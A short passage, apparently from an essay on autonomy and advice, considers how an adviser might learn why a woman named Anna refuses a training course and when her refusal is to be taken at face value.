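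An adviser can do better by finding out why Anna refuses. She may believe that women usually fail the course, which the firm's records could correct. Or she may expect her husband to stop her from seeing her sister if she enrols, in which case her answer reflects his power more than her own wishes. Anna could also talk to women who have taken the training, including some who regret it. If she still refuses when she knows the facts and would be safe either way, anyone who insists that she secretly wants to accept would need evidence from her own life, such as a course she once started in private.
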